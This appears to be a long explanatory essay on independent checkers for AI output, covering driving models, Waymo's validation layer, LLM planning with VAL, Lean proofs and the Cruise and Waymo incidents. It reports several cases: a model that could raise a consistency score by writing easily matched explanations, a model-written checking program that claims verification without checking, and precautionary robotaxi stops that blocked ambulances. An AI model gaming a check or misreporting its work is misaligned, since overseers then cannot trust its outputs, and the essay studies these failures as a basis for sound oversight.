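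One scene in the paper shows how a model's explanation and trajectory can agree but both be wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model overlooked the barriers at a construction site and described ordinary driving at a steady speed behind a red car. A trajectory that continued straight ahead would have matched that description. The explanation and the trajectory come from the same camera images, and the part of the model that produces the trajectory also reads the explanation, so a single error can affect both.

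Disagreement doesn't show which output is wrong either. At a stop sign, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never moved off. An arbiter that discarded both outputs would have lost a correct explanation. The movement labels are also coarse, so a car that stops two metres past the line can still match an instruction to stop.

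NVIDIA used this check for training and evaluation, though the paper mentions runtime monitoring as a possible use of written reasoning. As a rough estimate, if the scores are shares of trajectories, 170 of every 1,000 from the final model don't match their explanations and 37 lead to a close encounter. An alarm based on the check would at best catch all 37 and also flag 133 others. If mismatches were unrelated to close encounters, it would catch about 6 and miss 31. The paper doesn't report how many trajectories fall in both groups. The scenes all required a driving decision, so the alarm might sound less often in ordinary driving.

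Rewarding agreement between a model's explanations and its driving also makes that agreement weaker evidence afterwards, because the model can raise its score either by driving as it says it will or by writing explanations that are easy to match under the rules. An arbiter that used the same rules on the road would be relying on a check the model had been trained to pass.

Generating the explanation also takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each decision. A car at 20 metres per second travels 1.4 metres in those 70 milliseconds. But in 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model left the drivable area 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without reasoning. Their rates of close encounters, 3% and 4%, were too uncertain to show a difference. NVIDIA also reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human intervention, but doesn't say how far it drove.

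### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the company has more reason to check trajectories on board. Its 2025 account describes a separate validation layer that verifies the learned model's trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

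This is clearer than Huang's description because it specifies what the arbiter tests. But Waymo also says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. This departs from SafetyNet's hand-written checks and from Sha's advice to keep the critical component simple. A learned checker may be able to judge situations that no short rule covers, such as who should give way at a blocked junction, but someone then has to verify the checker too. Waymo doesn't disclose which of the layer's tests are fixed calculations and which are learned, or what the car does after a rejection.

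The layer's independence is also hard to judge because neither post gives enough detail. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the 2025 account, the part of the model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the plan and its check. That risk is smaller if the layer has its own perception.

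Some conflicts never reach the layer as separate outputs. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. One part of its model maps the open space. Another part, a vision-language model that interprets images using general knowledge, can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it uses them for hints. The main model then resolves any conflict between the hint and the open lane internally, so an outside arbiter can't inspect the decision.

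Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Waymo has far more driverless experience than most of its rivals, which gives the claim some credibility, but the company published no test results to support it. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) also points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour Waymo because of its long head start.

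### Crash-test ratings and company claims

Euro NCAP, the European car safety body, gave the CLA the highest overall score of the cars it assessed in 2025. This award was narrower than Huang's claim to the CES audience that the CLA had just been rated the world's safest car. According to The EV Report's *Mercedes-Benz CLA Leads Euro NCAP 2025 Safety Rankings*, the overall score is a weighted sum of four parts: adult occupant protection, child occupant protection, vulnerable road user protection, and safety assistance.

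NVIDIA says its software contributed to the result, and in its launch announcement it credits the car's active safety features. The rating is reasonable evidence that those features work in Euro NCAP's tests. It doesn't measure whether the evaluator hands over control at the right moment, because a car with no second driving system can earn a high score through strong bodywork and good emergency braking.

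Huang also said that every line of the system's code was safety certified. Certification can show that engineers followed a careful process and that the program runs as intended. But a learned system's behaviour depends mostly on the weights set in training, and certified code can run a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Waymo claims more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which is closer to what matters to passengers, but this figure covers the whole system and can't show how much the validation layer contributes.

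Huang's keynote and NVIDIA's announcement don't report how often the evaluator switches systems or how often the two systems disagree, and Waymo's two posts don't give a rejection rate. None of the four sources cites an independent test of the arbiter. A switching rate alone would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the learned system is rarely wrong or that the evaluator misses most of its errors. To distinguish these cases, a tester could hide a pedestrian from the learned system in simulation and count how often the evaluator switches systems in time for the car to stop.

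## Language-model planners, proofs and formal checkers

Huang didn't explain what the CLA's evaluator tests, and no exact rule covers everything a car may meet on the road. Some tasks are easier for an arbiter because people can write down every relevant rule. A delivery plan, a puzzle solution or a mathematical proof is correct if each step obeys the rules, and a program can check that regardless of who produced it. Such checkers suit language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, because these models can propose a plan for almost any task but may include impossible steps.

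Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In this design, a large language model (LLM) proposes a plan, and a set of programs called critics test it. If the critics find errors, software combines their feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the model reaches a limit on attempts. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), which applies the method to travel planning, sets the limit at ten rounds.

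Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics evaluate style and preferences, which a second language model can do. A plan must pass all the hard critics, and any guarantee about the plan comes only from them.

### A three-step plan with an error

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain planning with a delivery from Paris to London. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris. A file in the planning language PDDL lists each action's preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it, and its effects, which are the facts it changes. A language model proposes this plan:

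| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive the truck from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, cities connected | Passes, and the truck is now in London |
| 2. Load the package in Paris | Truck and package both in Paris | Fails, because the truck is in London |
| 3. Unload the package in London | Package in truck, truck in London | Not reached |

VAL, a standard program for checking such plans, goes through the steps in order and updates the facts after each one. It stops at step 2 because the truck is not in Paris when the package is due to be loaded. It is more useful for the critic to report this reason than to return only "try again". The model can then propose loading the package, driving to London and unloading it there. VAL accepts this plan because every precondition holds and the package ends up in London. VAL has to test the goal separately, because a plan that loads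 the package and unloads it again in Paris also meets every precondition but doesn't get the package to London.

VAL checks plans formally, and a pass guarantees that the plan works in the world the PDDL file describes. If the file lists Paris and London as connected by road, VAL will accept a plan to drive a truck between them, although a real truck needs a ferry or train to cross the Channel.

Retries are also safer with VAL than with the imperfect checker that Wan and colleagues analysed, where each new proposal raised the chance of accepting something unsafe. VAL accepts only plans that are valid under the description, so the model can retry as often as the budget allows. If it never succeeds, though, the loop doesn't show whether the problem was impossible or just too hard for the model.

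### Results from GPT-4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

In early tests on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 problems. With feedback from VAL, a plan checker, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds, and it reached 70% on delivery problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, the same loop solved only about 10%, because VAL can accept a correct plan only if the model eventually proposes one. New names don't change the logic of a puzzle, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans.

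Models trained to reason at length before answering made better use of the feedback. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It solved 24% alone and 98% within seven rounds of feedback. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, feedback raised its score from 13% to 44%. The model was poor at recognising impossible problems. Given 100 of them, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54, all of which VAL would have rejected.

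By 2026, language models could compete with conventional planners, which search systematically through possible actions. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of over 1,000 steps. The table shows how many each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings instead.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
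| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

So language models can now plan, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and its plans still need checking. The models in this test received no feedback, and VAL checked only their final plans, so the results don't show how much a feedback loop would now help. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports that precise error messages sometimes helped fix a nearly correct plan but didn't reliably produce valid plans. Its main method instead trains a specialised model on plans that VAL has accepted.

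Another approach gives the planning to conventional software. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), the language model only writes the Sokoban puzzle as a PDDL problem, using rules that people have already written and checked. A parser tests whether the problem is well formed, and a conventional planner solves it. The plan is correct for the puzzle as the model wrote it. But if the model puts a box in the wrong square, the problem can still be well formed, and the planner will correctly solve a different puzzle.

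### When a robot should look again

*A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) applies LLM-Modulo to robots, whose plans must specify movements as well as the order of actions. It assumes that the checker has a formal description of the problem. A robot that relies on a camera has to produce part of that description itself. It can make a perception error, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, or a planning error, such as detecting her but still planning to drive on.

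In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) measure two kinds of uncertainty separately because they need different remedies. Perception uncertainty is doubt about what is in the image, and decision uncertainty is doubt about whether the plan obeys the rules. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and despite the name, a higher "uncertainty score" means the system is more certain.

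To set up the perception score, the researchers ran the model's image classifier on about 3,000 labelled objects in 542 simulated driving images and recorded its confidence in each correct label. Suppose the classifier gives a new object a confidence of 0.80 for "pedestrian" and 0.15 for the next most likely label, "stop sign". The score is the share of the 3,000 labelled objects whose correct label received more than 0.15. If 2,760 of them did, the score is 0.92.

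The robot starts planning only if the score is above 0.7. Otherwise it takes another image by turning the camera, switching cameras or waiting briefly, and repeats this until the score is high enough. Taking another image is an empirical check that the robot runs only when the score is too low. In thick fog the score might never rise, so a real robot would also need a time limit and a fallback.

Bhatt and colleagues claim too much when they describe the score as a lower bound on the probability that the labels are correct. Their statistical method, conformal prediction, guarantees an average error rate for a cut-off chosen in advance, but here the cut-off depends on the image. The score is also high when the classifier is very confident in a wrong label, so the robot won't look again.

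For the decision score, the researchers had the language model write plans for 400 images. A program turned each plan into a sequence of states, and a model checker tested the sequence against ten logical rules, such as "if there is a pedestrian, wait". This check can be slow when the rules involve many facts, so the robot doesn't run it while driving. Instead, it asks the language model whether the plan obeys the rules, and uses the earlier results to convert the model's confidence in "yes" into a score. It executes the plan only if the score is at least 0.7. This score is only a statistical estimate based on the model checker's formal results.

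The table gives the average results for 50 real driving scenes.

| Set-up | Perception score | Decision score | Probability of obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 0.28 | – |
| Original model, looking again | 0.94 | 0.31 | 32% |
| Trained on checked plans, looking again | 0.94 | 0.93 | 93% |
| Same, but without training images that had low perception scores | 0.94 | 0.96 | 96% |

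Looking again made the robot more certain of what it saw but hardly improved its plans. Nearly all the improvement in the plans came from training the model on plans that had passed the model checker. This supports separating uncertainty about perception from uncertainty about planning, since a better image can't correct a model that detects a pedestrian but doesn't account for her in its plan.

After training, 4 of the 50 plans still broke a rule. All four had decision scores below 0.7, so the robot would not have executed them. Four cases are too few to show that the threshold is reliable, and the result doesn't include how many acceptable plans the threshold would also have blocked. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was small even in 2024, so the scores indicate little about what current models can do.

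The rules themselves also need checking. One requires the car to wait whenever there is a pedestrian, and another requires it to move forward whenever there is no stop sign or traffic light. Read literally, the two conflict when someone crosses the road where there is neither. Checking the rules for logical consistency would reveal this before any plan was tested.

### How a proof checker settles a dispute

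Language models can disagree about whether a proof is valid. A proof checker such as Lean settles the disagreement once the theorem, the definitions and every step are written in a formal language. A small core program tests whether each step follows from what came before. If one doesn't, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed. The theorem may still be true, because a different proof might work.

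*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, shows how an answer can be made easier, in stages, to check. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a one-line program that tried every divisor up to the number's square root, about 21,781, and answered yes. Someone who doubted the answer would have to trust the program or write another.

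The model then produced a Pratt certificate, a short list of numbers that lets anyone confirm that a number is prime. For a smaller prime, 131, a checker uses the prime factors of 130, which are 2, 5 and 13, and a suitable starting number, here 2. The checker first confirms that 2¹³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 131. Dividing the exponent by each prime factor in turn gives 2⁶⁵, 2²⁶ and 2¹⁰, which leave remainders of 130, 53 and 107. Since none of these is 1, the powers of 2 take exactly 130 steps to return to 1 and pass through 130 different remainders on the way. None of those remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 131, and together they include every number from 1 to 130, so 131 has no smaller divisor except 1.

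For 474,397,531, the certificate needs only five such calculations, because subtracting 1 from it gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. The certificate proves that the number is prime only if the theory behind the test is correct, so the model finally wrote a Lean project containing the certificate, that theory and a proof that this particular number is prime. Because Lean checked the proof, readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but they do have to trust Lean's core program and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

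### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The one-line program also shows how a formal statement can go wrong. It reports that a number is prime if it finds no divisor between 2 and the number's square root. If someone reuses it for the number 1, it has no divisors to try and reports that 1 is prime, which is false by the usual definition. If someone used this rule to define primes in Lean, Lean would accept a proof that 1 is prime, because every step would be valid.

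Lean can't detect this kind of error, because it has no information about what the author meant, so a person has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For primes this is easy, because Lean's library has a standard definition. A new research result may depend on many new definitions, and one unintended condition could turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. But reading the statement is still usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

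An informal argument leaves the reader more to check than a complete formal proof does. Before writing the Lean project, Claude explained in ordinary language why a valid certificate proves that a number is prime. Bowers and Ludäscher warn that such an explanation can be ambiguous or contain invented claims. Someone has to follow all of it, because even a confident, well-written argument may contain a gap. With a complete Lean proof, the reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim, though even a perfect match doesn't show that the result is new or interesting.

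Testing a program and proving it correct differ in the same way. The prime-number program gives the right answers for 91, 131 and 474,397,531, and would pass thousands of similar tests. Testing would reveal its error only if somebody thought to try 1. A proof covers every input that the program's specification allows, so an attempt to prove this program right for every positive whole number would fail at 1.

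A proof covering every whole number above 1 could succeed if it assumed that the computer calculates square roots accurately enough. The proof would be correct but wouldn't protect a user who entered 1. Testing is still useful after a proof because it can show that the specification or an assumption doesn't fit how people use the program.

### When most of the answers are wrong

Many questions have no formal checker like Lean. Bowers and Ludäscher repeated their experiment with a legal dispute over whether a woman who checks hotel websites for disability access could sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. The model turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with 52 links marking attacks and 40 marking support. A program confirmed that every link joined two arguments on the map. This shows that the map is well formed, but a lawyer still has to judge whether it represents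 the precedents correctly.

The model also wrote the checking program, part of which checks nothing. The published version reads which briefs each attack comes from and targets, but makes no comparison before printing a message that it has verified their chronological order. An arbiter that relied on that message would accept an untested claim.

A common substitute for a formal checker is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This removes random slips but doesn't help with errors that the answers share. Suppose the question is what a shirt cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to £20. A model that tends to add 20% back will usually answer £24, although the correct answer is £25. Taking more samples would make £24 more likely to be the most frequent answer, just as extra sensor channels don't help if they all have the same weakness.

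In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) try to correct such majorities using only further answers from the same model. Their method finds the two most common answers among 24 ordinary solutions, then gathers two more sets of answers. For one set, the model states its interpretation of the question before solving it. For the other, the model receives one possible interpretation and works through the problem again.

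Let b₁, f₁ and g₁ be the number of times the majority answer appears in the original set and the two additional sets, and b₂, f₂ and g₂ the same for the runner-up. ARBITER switches to the runner-up only if this score is above zero:

Δ = log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of additional answers in each set that match either of the two leading answers. A set counts for less if many of its answers match neither.

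In one of the paper's cases, the original vote was 18 to 4 for the wrong answer. The additional sets favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8 and by 4 to 0. If both weights are 1, the score is about 0.7 and ARBITER correctly switches to the runner-up. Without the set of four, it would not have switched. The formula compares ratios, so four unanimous answers can outweigh a much larger but divided set.

The researchers tested three models on the same 2,089 mathematics questions, which gave 6,267 final answers. ARBITER overrode the majority 168 times. It corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 right ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 55. The net gain of 43 correct answers is less than 1% of the 6,267. Across the nine combinations of model and test, accuracy rose by between 0 and 3 percentage points.

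ARBITER missed much of the possible improvement. On one set of school word problems, the model Qwen3-4B got 94.5% right by majority vote and 94.8% with ARBITER, but one of its two most common answers was correct 97.3% of the time. Cai and colleagues also tried asking the model to review its answers and using its internal signals to rank them, but most of these methods did worse than majority vote. A stable, coherent group of answers can still be wrong, and ARBITER can't choose the correct answer if it isn't among the samples. The researchers haven't tested the method on the largest models or outside mathematics.

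### Is a second language model an independent check?

A different language model can also review the answer. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) object in *GURU* that such a reviewer often shares the first model's training background and blind spots. Both models might misread the same sentence or accept the same invented reference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This problem is worse when a model reviews its own work. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour connected points so that no two neighbours matched. It did worse when it criticised its own solutions, because it sometimes rejected a correct one and ended with a wrong one.

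But later evidence shows that a model can find real errors in its own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had each model check its plan one action at a time, testing the preconditions and writing down the new state, much as VAL does. The model revised the plan until it judged the plan correct or ran out of rounds. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

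This answers the claim that self-criticism is useless, but the model still needs an external checker. About one in ten of the final plans was still wrong, and a user without VAL would not know which. On harder delivery problems, the success rate rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. The problems also had explicit rules, so the model could follow an exact procedure. It has no list of preconditions to work through when judging whether a travel plan is pleasant or a legal precedent applies.

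A second model's objection is often more useful than its approval. If it reports that step 2 loads the package in Paris while the truck is in London, anyone can confirm the error. An arbiter can therefore use a second model to search for errors, test each reported error exactly where possible, and treat approval as weak evidence, since it gives the arbiter nothing specific to confirm. The arbiter should use ordinary software for questions that have exact answers, such as whether a cited document exists, and use the model to judge whether the document supports the claim.

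### Learned proposals and validated solvers in GURU

GURU, an engineering and operations system from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, divides authority similarly. Language models turn a person's request into a structured record and help people review evidence. Specialised learned models then propose actions, rank them or predict what will happen. A rules engine compares each consequential action with fixed limits and can veto it. Finally, a solver that engineers have validated for that kind of problem, such as an airflow or orbit calculation, confirms or rejects the result. Grosvenor and colleagues base the design on Simplex, with the validated solver as the trusted side and the rules engine as the switch.

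The records include units, so the rules engine can compare values given in different units. If a learned model proposes a turn of 30 degrees and the limit is 0.5 radians, the engine can convert the proposal to 0.52 radians and reject it.

The most direct test simulated the airflow around aircraft shapes that the system had not seen before. Such a simulation is useful only if it converges, meaning its repeated calculations settle on a stable answer. GURU raised the share of simulations that converged from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases with one attempt each. It also ran 54 live cases at speeds up to Mach 6. When the researchers removed the rules layer, the share of cases that properly captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points.

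Convergence doesn't prove that a simulation matches reality. GURU can derive an aircraft's shape from images, and if that shape is wrong, a validated solver may still accurately calculate the airflow around it. As with a PDDL file or a Lean definition, the check begins after a person or a system has described the problem, so it can miss errors in the description.

In a test on orbital collision risk, a learned model combined with a validated orbit calculator scored highest of five methods, which included language models trained for the task. The researchers take this as evidence that the safer design does not reduce accuracy, though the test covered only one task.

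The other applications are less mature. MSBAI used a real re-entry in 2026 to demonstrate, in separate stages, a system for keeping aircraft clear of falling space debris. It coordinated teams of 200 aircraft only in simulation. For nuclear reactors, several of the combined safety mechanisms are still research goals. MSBAI's own researchers ran these tests, which mostly measure whether the system completes useful work. They provide weaker evidence of how often the rules engine would stop a dangerous action or wrongly stop a safe one.

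## When the cautious choice did harm: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

GURU's rules engine can veto a proposal and wait for a better one, but a car in traffic has no neutral option, because braking, waiting and driving on all affect the people around it. As a precaution, Cruise had designed its robotaxis to pull out of the way after a collision. In San Francisco in 2023, one tried to do this while a pedestrian lay trapped underneath it. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to stop at dark traffic lights and request confirmation from staff, also as a precaution. When they did this in 2025, some blocked emergency vehicles.

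### Minimal risk conditions

Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. This closely follows J3016, SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. The draft replaces wording that called for a "low-risk operating condition".

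The definition of a minimal risk condition requires the car to be stable and stopped but doesn't specify where, so a stop at the kerb, in a fast lane or in the middle of a junction can qualify. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the condition need not be the least risky one available. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet. He also expects SAE to rename the term "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets. An arbiter instructed to "reach a minimal risk condition" therefore still has most of the decision to make.

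### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

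Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in their reports. The table follows his merged timeline, with times measured from when the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the robotaxi's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
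| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan point to a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her on and off |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software correctly labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
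| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

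Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Its worst decision was to start moving again a twentieth of a second after it first stopped, which dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car moved because its software had labelled the collision a side impact. The software inferred the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before, and the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that this label led the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software was wrong about where the car was. According to Koopman, the robotaxi had been in the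 lane nearest the kerb all along, so it had little to gain by moving.

The car finally stopped because its software treated wheel slip as a fault, a check that involved no labels. At one point the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for 30 metres. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

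Cruise paid for both reports, and Exponent's is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Stop here or pull over

Two parts of the software had produced outputs that were hard to reconcile. The part that triggered the braking had detected an obstacle directly ahead and flagged it as a possible person. A quarter of a second later, the collision software placed the impact at the side. Checking the two outputs against each other would have cast doubt on the side-impact label, though a car can brake for one object and be hit by another.

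A better check would have tested, regardless of the impact label, whether everyone the car had recently been tracking was now somewhere known and clear of it. The car could pull over if they were, and otherwise should stay where it was. When the robotaxi stopped, it had last identified the woman as a pedestrian about two seconds earlier and had no position for her, so it would have failed this test. The test checks for consistency with the car's own earlier outputs and doesn't require a sensor under the car. The Tempe car also lacked such a check. Koopman similarly writes that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before it moves.

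The check would sometimes hold a car in place unnecessarily. If a pedestrian stepped behind a parked van after a light bump, the car would also have no position for them and would block the lane until someone looked. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxi strandings pushed Cruise towards moving cars out of the way quickly. He still thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision. Here the wait would have been very brief, because staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. The arbitration graphs of Spieker and colleagues use an emergency stop as the last fallback, but in this case staying put should have been the first.

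California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the DMV, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cruise eventually shut down.

### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

At some traffic lights that had lost power, Waymo's cars waited for a person to look before they moved. This is the obvious remedy if Cruise's mistake was to move before a person had looked.

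On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a staff member to confirm that it should go. California's draft rules call this person a remote assistant, who can advise a car but doesn't drive it. The request is an empirical check, since the person contributes a judgement that the car didn't have. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

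According to *Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026), the company's answer to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

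Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to collect it. Ordinary congestion, rather than dark traffic lights, caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. There were fewer robotaxis than that in the area, so many must have stopped more than once.

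The harm was still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline.

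Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It does not say in its blog post or its filing how many of those crossings involved a confirmation, or how often staff told a car to stay where it was. Without the second figure, nobody outside the company can weigh how much safety the check added against the delays.

Smith asks what the cars were doing while they waited. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a car simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, he says it arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback.

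### Why the check failed when many cars asked

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43. That ratio works if cars rarely request help and do so at different times.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 operators serve 800 cars in a city and each request takes half a minute. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests, so the fleet makes about eight requests a minute and a car rarely has to wait.

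In a blackout, each car might drive for only ten minutes between requests. If no car had to wait, 800 cars would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the operators can answer. The queue therefore grows until 400 cars are waiting and 400 are driving, which brings demand down to the 40 requests a minute that the operators can answer. Each wait then lasts ten minutes.

A test of one car or one junction would never reveal this. The outage is a common cause that makes every car uncertain at once, much as heavy spray weakens three sensor channels together. It also overloads the people who are supposed to resolve the uncertainty.

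The queue can be worse in real traffic than calculated because a waiting car can block another robotaxi, and staff may have to free one before the other can move. Smith noticed this in pictures of the outage. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays, since he has seen this weakness elsewhere in the industry. He also points out that if the blackout had taken down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any remote help.

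Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage exposed a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants rules that require backup remote staff for such emergencies. In the invented example, doubling the operators to 40 would almost remove the queue, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Halving the number of requests would have the same effect on the queue, and this is closer to what Waymo did. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so a car approaching a dark light there has good evidence that the light is off. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

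But marking a region doesn't resolve every case. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that has received notice of the blackout must still detect the officer and follow the officer's signals. A car that requests help also needs a time limit for the reply and a safe action to take if none arrives, such as turning off before the junction and waiting at the kerb.

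Adding remote staff would not guarantee correct answers either. Cruise's remote staff saw the woman on the robotaxi's bonnet but described the crash as a minor collision, and the company took two hours to reclassify it as major.

### What regulators did in 2026

The California DMV announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. They must also report immobilised cars, and their remote staff must meet licensing and training standards. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

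These rules address the blocked ambulance and the dispatcher on hold more directly than the queue. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from cars, and the announcement includes no minimum number of remote staff. A 2024 state law already required the 30-second hotline, so the rules were not simply a response to the outage.

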